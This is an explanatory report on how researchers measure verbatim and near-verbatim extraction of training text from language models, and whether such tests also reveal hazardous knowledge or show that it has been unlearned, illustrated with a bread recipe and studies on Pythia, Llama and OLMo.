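# Whether extracting training text from a language model also measures its dangerous knowledge

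## Memorized text, hazardous knowledge and the case for one measure

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous collections of web pages, books, scientific articles and computer code, and they can later reproduce some of that material word for word. Publishers and authors want to know how often this happens, and researchers have built increasingly careful ways to measure it. Other researchers measure hazardous knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This report examines whether a test for copied text also shows how much hazardous knowledge a model can supply, and what such a test can prove when a developer announces that its model has "unlearned" that knowledge after training.

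### How a model learns and continues a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training changes these weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the prediction slightly closer to the actual token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller scale, with chosen material. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

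Whatever a trained model has kept of one document is in its weights, mixed with what it has kept of many others. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can locate a single training example in a model and delete it the way they could delete an entry from a database.

Suppose that the training data included a recipe from an imaginary baker's book that reads, "Mix 500 grams of flour with 350 grams of water, 10 grams of salt and 2 grams of dried yeast; leave the dough overnight in a cool kitchen, until it has doubled and trembles like a custard when you nudge the bowl." If the model is then given the words "leave the dough to", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Rise" might get 70 per cent and "rest" 20 per cent, with thousands of unlikely tokens sharing the remainder. Sampling means drawing one token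 at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token and repeats the step with the longer text, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead.

Products such as ChatGPT combine a language model with other components, including web access. A passage that the product copies from a live web page is not evidence of what the model's weights retain from training.

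### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage when its weights encode information about that specific passage, so that it gives the passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorized passage in its output. Both definitions come from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). A tester usually splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it generates the rest (the suffix). Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each part, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). With the bread recipe, the tester might supply the text as far as "until it has" and see what the model generates next.

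Any competent model would predict "doubled" at that point, because many recipes use the word there. But the custard sentence could end in many ways, and a model that wasn't trained on the baker's book would be unlikely to give this exact ending a high probability. If a model does, the best explanation is that it learned the ending from the passage in training, so extraction counts as evidence of memorization.

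Reproducing training text shows memorization only if the tester can rule out that the text was easy to guess. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which guessing was the explanation. Pythia 6.9B, a research model, was given part of a list of medical abbreviations and produced the next ones exactly as they appeared in a training document. The sequence occurred only once in the training data, so the model seemed to have memorized it from a single reading, but a version saved before training reached the sequence produced the same words. To rule out guessing, Cooper and colleagues insist on a matched comparison. The tester also scores comparable text that the model cannot have seen, such as a newer book by the same author, and claims memorization only for passages to which the model assigns a higher probability than it does to the unseen text. The comparison also helps when the prompt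 contains the answer. A capable model that is told to repeat a sentence will repeat training text and unseen text equally well, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

Failure to extract a passage does not show that the model hasn't memorized it. The tester may have chosen the wrong prefix or given up too soon. A passage can also be far more probable than unseen text of the same kind, yet still too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights are public, so that anyone can run and modify it), had memorized 68.5 per cent of the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. But someone willing to make 100,000 attempts at each passage could extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. A tester who stopped there and reported that the rest was not memorized would have been wrong about more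 than half the novel.

### Wording, facts and abilities

Even if the custard sentence has left no trace, the recipe may have left something else. A model can keep a recipe's wording, its facts, or the ability to use those facts in a task, and these are three different things. The facts, such as 350 grams of water to 500 grams of flour and a long rise in the cool, can be written in any words. Given 800 grams of flour, a model that can use these facts will answer that the dough needs 560 grams of water, a figure that appears nowhere in the recipe. Given a very warm kitchen, it will recommend a shorter rise or less yeast.

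Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish wording from facts in much the same way. Their example of a fact is that cats see well at night because their eyes contain more rods than human eyes do. A user can reasonably expect a model to answer a question about this correctly even if the explanation appeared only in the middle of an encyclopedia-style article in its training data. They therefore test whether a model has memorized a document's wording by prompting it with a prefix, and whether it has learned the document's facts by asking it questions. They note that models very often learn facts without memorizing verbatim any document that states them.

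The line between facts and abilities is less sharp, but it is real. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". A model with that weakness might correctly state how much yeast goes into the baker's overnight loaf, but fail to name the loaf when given the amount of yeast. Being able to recall a fact in only one direction is a poor basis for solving problems.

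The user's skill also matters. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, observe that a distinction between access to information and operational skill has framed the literature on AI and biological risk since it began. Someone can follow a good recipe and still bake a bad loaf, because even a flawless explanation of kneading may not teach them when to stop.

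### What courts and safety assessors look for

Copyright law is mostly concerned with wording. The U.S. Copyright Office's circular *Works Not Protected by Copyright* uses recipes as an example. A list of ingredients or a simple set of directions gets no protection. A creative explanation of how or why to do something may be protected, but the ingredients, the process and the finished dish are not. The baker's publisher could therefore object to someone copying the description of the trembling custard, but would have no claim to the 350 grams of water. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced at length when given their opening sentences, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Near copies can matter too. Bogen and colleagues point out that American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression,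 a test that no formula captures. That test still compares only expression, so anyone may restate the facts.

A safety assessor cares more about the content of a model's output than its exact wording, because a dangerous laboratory protocol is still dangerous when paraphrased. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim in biology and chemistry as preventing models from meaningfully advancing weapons development and keeping such capabilities out of novices' hands. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The same report acknowledges that much of the relevant information is already on the internet. The worry is that a model helps a novice find it faster and adapts it to the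 novice's situation. Assessors therefore ask what a model knows and can do, and ultimately how much uplift it provides, meaning how much better people do a task with its help than with ordinary resources alone.

### Why one measure might serve both

Despite these differences, protected text and hazardous knowledge both enter a model through its training data, and the model may output either when someone asks. The preventive measures therefore overlap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data curation can reduce copyright violations and remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) treat the knowledge behind biological, chemical or cyber misuse as something a model acquires in training, and they compare ways of limiting it by filtering the training text or by unlearning.

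Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer contains, or no longer outputs, chosen content. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), researchers first proposed it to protect privacy and copyright, and only later to remove hazardous capabilities. If developers offer unlearning for both purposes, it seems reasonable to test how well it achieves each with the same measure.

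Extraction tests are also practical, because the document serves as the answer key and the tester needs neither expert graders nor laboratory volunteers. Comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and restricted by law and ethics, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks instead. A successful extraction is also informative whatever the tester is worried about. A model that recites the bread recipe has revealed the quantities as well as the custard, even if it would have trouble answering a direct question about them.

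One finding hints at a closer link between reciting a text and understanding it. Many models of moderate size can continue the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. The Stanford AI Lab found that the same continuation appeared when the prompt replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys or rearranged the sentence. It concluded that verbatim recall relies on abstract features of the text and is closely tied to a model's general language ability. If so, a test of verbatim recall might also measure some knowledge of the content. But the experiment shows only that related meanings can trigger memorized wording, and a safety assessor would need to know whether a model that hasn't memorized the wording also lacks the knowledge.

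### Why it might not

The simplest reason to doubt that extraction tests also measure dangerous knowledge is that a model can convey information without repeating the text it came from. Suppose a model trained on a bread recipe tells a user to mix flour with 70% of its weight in water and leave the dough overnight. This conveys most of what is useful in the recipe, but scores zero on a test that looks for the recipe's exact sentences. Allowing a few changed words would hardly help, since almost every word is different.

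A model may also work out something it has never read by combining other things it has learned, and then there is no source passage to extract. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which is innocuous but enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. They add that removing the whole curriculum from the training data would be absurdly broad. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that even after a developer has made a model unlearn a specific hazardous topic, the model may reconstruct the capability from the harmless knowledge it retains. They consider unlearning most workable for privacy and legal compliance, where the target is a set of identifiable data points, and much less so for controlling capabilities.

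A user may already have the dangerous information that a model lacks. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has a dangerous recipe from another source and needs a model only to explain its finer points or provide one missing detail that is innocuous by itself. A score for how well the model recites the original document would not measure that kind of help.

A high extraction score can overstate a model's dangerous knowledge, because most text that a model might recite is harmless. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized much of a thriller, which matters to the book's publisher but not to a biosecurity team. Even if the extracted text is technical, the model might be able to repeat it but not apply it.

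These objections show that a model's ability to recite training text can diverge from its hazardous knowledge, but not how often or by how much. Bogen and colleagues and Barez and colleagues argue mainly from examples and earlier studies, and an imperfect measure can still be useful. An extraction test could stand in for more difficult and more dangerous tests of hazardous knowledge if the two rise and fall together in practice. That would have to hold in small and large models, for obscure and much-copied documents, and before and after unlearning. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that nobody can extract one sentence of a hazardous manual from its model, even though the model could still explain the manual to anyone who asked.

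## How verbatim and near-verbatim extraction is measured

A developer's report that a sentence can't be extracted from its model depends on the test used. The tester chooses how much of the original text to supply, how the model's tokens are selected, how many attempts to allow and how closely an output must match. Changing any of these choices can turn a failed extraction into a successful one. A more lenient test finds more memorized text, but it also counts more text that the model produced without having memorized it.

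### The standard test

Most studies use a procedure called discoverable extraction. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first 50 tokens and has it generate 50 more by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the original suffix. The tester repeats this for several thousand passages, and the share extracted is the model's extraction rate. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that developers routinely publish such rates when they release a model, as in the reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

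Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains why researchers settled on roughly that length. Each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so the chance of a coincidental match falls steeply as the match gets longer. Five words such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any kitchen scene, whether or not the model was trained on a particular novel containing them. At 37 words, coincidence is generally no longer a reasonable explanation.

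Extraction rates are hard to compare between studies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. They add that researchers computed these averages with specific procedures on particular models and datasets. Differences in procedure, as well as in the models, may therefore contribute to the hundredfold range.

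### From one attempt to a probability

Greedy decoding takes little compute and is repeatable, since the same prefix always leads to the same output. But choosing the most probable token at every step doesn't always produce the most probable passage. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 40 per cent and a wrong token has 60 per cent. The rest of the memorized passage is almost certain after the correct token, while after the wrong one the text could continue in dozens of ways, none with more than a 10 per cent chance. The memorized passage then has a probability of nearly 40 per cent and no other passage has more than 6 per cent, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the wrong token.

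Hayes and colleagues found a case like this in Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so the output diverged from the original. Greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the suffix if the 37th token had been right. Sampling had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the entire suffix.

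Hayes and colleagues therefore propose measuring the extraction probability, which is the probability that the model, given the prefix, generates the suffix exactly. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

Here t₁ to t₅₀ are the tokens of the original suffix, and the vertical bar means "given". The tester can calculate this probability without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each suffix token. This takes no more compute than a greedy test. These studies usually assume top-40 sampling, in which the model draws only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any suffix token falls outside the top 40, the extraction probability is zero.

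The extraction probability of a 50-token suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be small even when every token is likely. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, the suffix has an extraction probability of only about 0.5 per cent. Researchers often count a passage as extractable if its extraction probability is at least 0.1 per cent. Even this low threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a suffix that meets it can differ from the model's most likely token at no more than nine of its 50 positions.

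The extraction probability also determines how many attempts someone would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Pythia passage, where p is 0.162, the first success takes about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At p = 0.001, reaching that chance requires about 3,000 attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the predicted ones.

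An extraction rate now depends on two choices, the number of attempts and the chance of success that the tester requires. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B. The greedy test extracted 1.3 per cent of them. With enough attempts, the rate rose to a maximum of 9.04 per cent. But when the tester required an even chance of success on each email, matching the greedy rate took more than 17 attempts. Requiring near certainty raised this to more than 169. The greedy rate thus understates what someone can extract with many attempts, though it overstates what they will extract with only a few.

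The greedy rate can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. When Hayes and colleagues held the required chance of success fixed, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. A developer who compares a model before and after a change to its training could make the same mistake, so a fall in the greedy rate is weak evidence that a text has become harder to extract.

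*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that fill in a text over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. It multiplies together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in.

The formula can also be applied to a suffix that isn't in the training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest that later work could use it to measure the risk of a model producing any chosen text, including harmful text. A safety assessor could compute how likely a model is to output a particular dangerous sentence, but the result would cover only that wording.

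### Counting near-verbatim matches

Exact matching counts a passage as not extracted if it differs from the original by even a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* gives an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The greedy continuation had a probability of 0.1477 but differed slightly from the novel, so it failed the standard test. The exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts. A third continuation, also nearly identical to the original, had a probability of 0.0671. The three probabilities add up to 0.3579, so someone who would accept any of these continuations would succeed in more than a third of attempts. This is a minimum, because other near matches exist.

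To decide what counts as near-verbatim, researchers use an edit distance, usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model reproduces "trembles like a custard when you nudge the bowl" but leaves out "a", the distance is one word. A simpler measure, the Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position. It would count a mismatch at almost every word after "like", because each has moved up one place. The *Gatsby* study measures in tokens and accepts a Levenshtein distance of up to five in a 50-token suffix.

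The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations within that distance. There are too many of these continuations to compute the sum directly. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token in a suffix has 31,999 possible replacements. There are 1,225 ways to choose two positions out of 50, so substituting exactly two tokens gives more than a trillion different suffixes. Allowing five edits, including insertions and deletions, gives far more.

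A tester could instead sample many continuations and count how many are close enough to the original. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it is slow. If the true probability of a near match is 0.01, the tester needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A reliable estimate at the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples for each passage, which is impractical for a whole book.

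*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* avoids most of this work with a modified beam search, a method that develops several continuations side by side. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates. At the final token it keeps all the candidates and knows the exact probability of each. It then discards those more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of generating a near match, because the search may have missed some.

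The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. It works well on memorized text because a memorized continuation stays close to the model's most likely tokens almost throughout, and the search keeps those paths. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was about 0.01, or 89.4 per cent of the estimate from 10,000 random samples. Twenty random samples contained no near match. For the passage described above, the search raised the total from 0.3579 to 0.716, which is about five times the probability of the exact suffix.

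The same study also found this difference in a larger sample, testing 10,000 Wikipedia sequences on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 per cent of the sequences exactly, and 1.62 per cent when up to five edits were allowed. Counting every sequence with an extraction probability of at least 0.001 raised these rates to 1.42 per cent for exact matches and 2.57 per cent for near matches. The standard test, greedy decoding with exact matching, therefore missed about three quarters of the sequences that the most sensitive test found. Rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text from after the model's training, so the looser standard alone does not explain the extra matches.

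Many of the edits are trivial. One *Gatsby* passage fell short of the exact-match threshold on Llama 2 70B because of the spacing around a dash, although near matches had a probability of at least 0.777. Five edits are too few for a real paraphrase. Cooper and colleagues say they keep the tolerance this small because it is hard to design a measure of similar meaning that detects memorization without also picking up what the model has learned in general.

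### Using unseen text to set the threshold

A model that tries often enough might produce any text by luck, so Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails it had not seen in training. They counted an email as extractable if the model had at least a 90 per cent chance of producing it within 500,000 attempts. The model could produce 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails, so luck or predictability could explain only a small part of the Enron result.

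Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a rule for setting the extraction probability above which a passage counts as memorized. Suppose a tester has 5,000 passages that were not in the model's training data and will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or one such passage in a thousand wrongly classified as memorized. The tester computes the extraction probability of all 5,000 and uses the fifth-highest as the threshold.

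The rule does not depend on any theory of how language models work. If the passage under test were also unseen, and of the same kind as the others, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, just under 0.1 per cent. Anything that makes text easy to produce without memorization, such as a stock phrase or a helpful prompt, also raises the scores of the unseen passages, and therefore the threshold.

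To estimate how many short matches could be guesses, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes and greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test flags unseen passages, was 1.84 per cent. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been guesses, and the matches alone don't show which. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the floor fell to 0.04 per cent. That floor came from a single match, which turned out to be text the model had seen in training.

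The thresholds differ even more when the test uses extraction probabilities. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model also produces many unseen suffixes of that length with near certainty. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about nine in a million. The shorter suffixes produced many more matches, but after subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues could claim memorization for only 1.06 per cent of the training passages using 10-token suffixes, compared with 2.64 per cent using 50-token suffixes.

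The comparison also exposes prompts that supply the output themselves, including ones less obvious than an instruction to repeat a sentence. One published method uses software to search for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and it treats the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed standard of success, Cooper and colleagues found such a string for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, using Llama 2 13B. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's release.

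A matched comparison is reliable only if the comparison text closely resembles the text under test. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester who wants to know whether a model has memorized an existing one has to compare it with other mysteries or with English prose in general. If the substitute is less predictable than the text under test, the threshold will be too low. This could matter a great deal for technical documents. Laboratory instructions and software manuals follow conventions that novels don't, so a threshold taken from fiction would make ordinary technical prose look memorized.

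The test can also be too strict. Recent text often quotes older text, and a quotation the model has memorized will raise the threshold for calling any other passage memorized. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 supposedly unseen Wikipedia passages had been in the training data in some form. At the strictest false-positive rate the sample allowed, removing those 12 raised the share of passages they could call memorized from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

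### Measuring a whole document

For a book, people usually want to know how much of it the model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues slide a window of 100 tokens through the text in small steps. At each step they treat the first 50 tokens as the prefix and compute the extraction probability of the other 50. The book's coverage is

characters inside at least one suffix that scores above the threshold ÷ characters in the book

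The windows overlap heavily, but each character counts only once.

The threshold again comes from unseen text. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues used another Dan Brown novel, published after the model was trained. They removed quotations from earlier works and set the threshold at the highest probability among the remaining passages. This threshold does not give a false-positive rate, because overlapping windows in one book are not independent samples. Still, a passage above the threshold is more probable than any of the remaining passages in the unseen novel.

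Across four books, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues used this method to arrive at the figure of 68.5 per cent for *The Da Vinci Code*. Borderline cases account for only part of that figure, since 55.6 per cent of the novel still qualified when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher. In a less well-known thriller, by contrast, only one window cleared the threshold.

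It takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an output whose probability is 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, at a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore add a query budget, a limit on how many attempts someone could realistically make, and reserve the term "extractably memorized" for passages that both clear the threshold and are nearly certain to appear within the budget.

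To have a 95 per cent chance of being extracted within 100,000 attempts, a passage needs an extraction probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. By this standard, someone could extract 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Accepting matches within five edits raises the share to 18.7 per cent. A developer could truthfully cite the 12.3 per cent figure and a publisher the 68.5 per cent figure for the same model.

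Other studies use "coverage" for a much weaker measure. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on copyrighted books, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. The researchers gave each model a detailed plot summary of an excerpt, asked for a passage in the author's style and repeated this 100 times. They then counted every run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book, excluding runs already in the summary.

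Cooper, who helped to develop the coverage measure used for *The Da Vinci Code*, argues that this procedure can't distinguish memorised text from guesses, because five words are too few and the summary supplies the names and events in their original order, so a capable model may rebuild short phrases from it. In 24 of the paper's 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent although no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to recreate. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a control and described the result as "near-zero extraction", but their coverage measure still gave 19.4 per cent for *The Handmaid's Tale*.

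The models could have memorized these books even if Cooper's criticism is correct. The longest single run in the paper was around 460 words, and Cooper accepts that runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction. But it is still unknown how much of the 85 to 90 per cent is memorized text. The researchers could have found out by running the same procedure on books published after the models' training, but they didn't.

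### Completing text that was never in the training data

These measurements assume that a model can't produce a long, distinctive passage that was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on web pages, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether they produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 150,000 of these openings word for word. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed as many as 40 per cent of them.

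Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They took 1,000 memorized sequences out of the training data, again removing only exact copies, and the retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Many of the sequences that models memorize this way are software licences and other boilerplate, which websites often copy with small changes.

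Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences that the model could still complete after they were deleted, and searched the training data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every sequence they checked. The filter had missed copies with small differences, such as a different date or an extra space, and the model had learned the passages from those. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the retrained model completed only about 1 per cent of the targets. Most of those were patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage independently.

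In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on corrupted copies of a recent text, for example with scrambled capitalization. The models could then write out the clean text, although no copy in the fine-tuning data shared a long run of tokens with it. The copies still contained the text's information, but a search for matching tokens would miss it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that such results are not counterexamples to extraction. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contains anything within a small edit distance of it, so a model that completes a near-duplicate is showing memorization. They object that Liu and colleagues treated sequences as unseen without removing the near-duplicates. The evidence favours this reply, particularly since it comes largely from Liu and colleagues' own search. But that search covered only a few sequences, because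 it took a lot of computation, and the models were small by current standards. Larger models may be better at reconstructing a text from fragments, as Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions imply. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "extraction" for completions that a tester has also traced to the training data, and they mainly criticize judging what a model was trained on by looking for identical strings. Cooper and colleagues reject that practice too. A successful extraction is therefore evidence that the model learned the passage from something very similar to it. It doesn't prove that a particular copy was in the training data, and deleting one copy doesn't ensure that the model can't reproduce the text.

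### The effect of surrounding text

Extraction tests usually give the model only a prefix. In many products the model also receives instructions or retrieved documents, which change the probability of every token that follows. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 50,000 passages of web text with three open-weight models. It computed the probability of each 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated document.

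Many passages stayed above the researchers' threshold in all three conditions, especially when the prefix was long. The added document made much less difference with a prefix of 128 tokens than with one of 32. Most of the passages that crossed the threshold were already close to it. Adding a document usually moved them below it, which fits earlier reports that retrieval reduces leakage, but some passages became extractable only when a document was present.

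The study used a low threshold, a probability of roughly one in nine million. Extracting a passage at that level with 95 per cent confidence would take some 27 million attempts, so many of the changes would make no difference to an ordinary user. They matter more to the reliability of the measurement, because two testers using the same model and passage can reach opposite verdicts on a borderline case if only one of them places a document before the prefix. A test that uses only bare prefixes will also miss passages that need such a document to become extractable.

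## Reciting a text compared with knowing what it says

A model that explains a recipe from its training data in its own words would fail even a near-verbatim extraction test. Paraphrastic extraction means recovering the content of a training passage in different words. This is closer to what a safety assessor wants to measure, but it is harder to score, and success is weaker evidence that the model learned the content from a particular document.

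### Scoring content instead of wording

The simplest scores still count shared words but tolerate more changes. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It tolerates insertions and omissions, but a paraphrase with new words in a new order still scores low. The terminology can be misleading. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, groups "approximate" and "paraphrased" memorization together and describes detecting them by edit distance, which would miss a recipe retold in new words.

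Overlap scores can also overstate memorization. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, describes high ROUGE-L scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages, where the model had learned a template rather than the particular text.

Other scores compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the similarity is usually scored up to a maximum of 1. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Extracting alignment data in open models* to look for training examples in the output of OLMo 2 13B. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice maths exercise with the same question, answer and worked solution as a training example, but different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a score based on edit distance was 0.699, well below the 0.9 that testers commonly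 require. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching missed at least nine tenths of the memorized examples.

That estimate depends on where they set the threshold. They chose 0.95 by reading examples and judging which ones were clearly copies, whereas Cooper and colleagues would have set it using text the model had not seen. They also compared each output with some 939,000 training examples and kept the closest. With so many candidates, a model that has only learned to write school maths exercises will sometimes come close to one of them. The best evidence of copying is therefore still the wording. The exercise above is convincing because both versions have the same numbers and even the odd abbreviation "Given Exp."

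A language model can recite training text less often while producing more text that is close to it in meaning. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a way to discourage recitation by adjusting a model's internal activity as it generates text. On Pythia 2.8B, a weak adjustment lowered the rate of exact reproduction, but the share of outputs that were close to the original in meaning without matching it exactly rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. Some of these outputs may be former exact copies that now differ by a few words. The paper also warns that its similarity score can't distinguish leaked information from texts that simply resemble each other.

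Testers can ask questions about a text instead of comparing passages. *Copyright Detective* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this alongside several similarity scores. One language model writes questions from a document, for example asking for the name of the building where Winston Smith lives in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The model under test answers them, and another model grades the answers by meaning. The tool also has a multiple-choice version, and its developers suggest that high accuracy indicates that the model had earlier exposure to the work's specific information. But a model could have learned where Winston Smith lives from a study guide or a review without processing the novel.

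Model graders can also assess more complex similarities. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to assess whether a text imitates another's style and narrative structure. It cites an earlier story-comparison tool whose scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings of plot and character. The tool therefore rates similarity much as people do, but neither can identify the source from similarity alone.

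All these scores are weaker evidence of a source than a long exact match, because content can vary much less than wording. Any workable recipe for the baker's overnight loaf needs similar quantities and a long, cool rise, so a correct paraphrase could come from the baker's book, other recipes or a general understanding of dough.

A researcher who controls the training data can distinguish memorized wording from knowledge of the facts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) took pairs of paraphrased sentences and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data of a set of research models. A model that tends to give the inserted versions a higher probability than their paraphrases has memorized wording, because knowing the facts would favour both versions equally. An outside tester usually can't run this experiment on a finished commercial model.

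### Copying a story without copying its sentences

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models for literal copying, non-literal copying and factual recall. The literal test gave each model 200 words from a novel and counted a match if its continuation had a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 against the next 50 words. The non-literal test gave each model the opening of a story based on an event in a well-known novel and asked for an original story. Software then compared the story with a list of about 20 events and the character names from a study guide to the novel. An overlap of more than five events or more than three characters counted as copying. The recall test used 589 short questions about the novels in the literal test and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones.

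| Model | Literal copying (%) | Event copying (%) | Character copying (%) | Factual recall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with a copying filter | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 36.1 |
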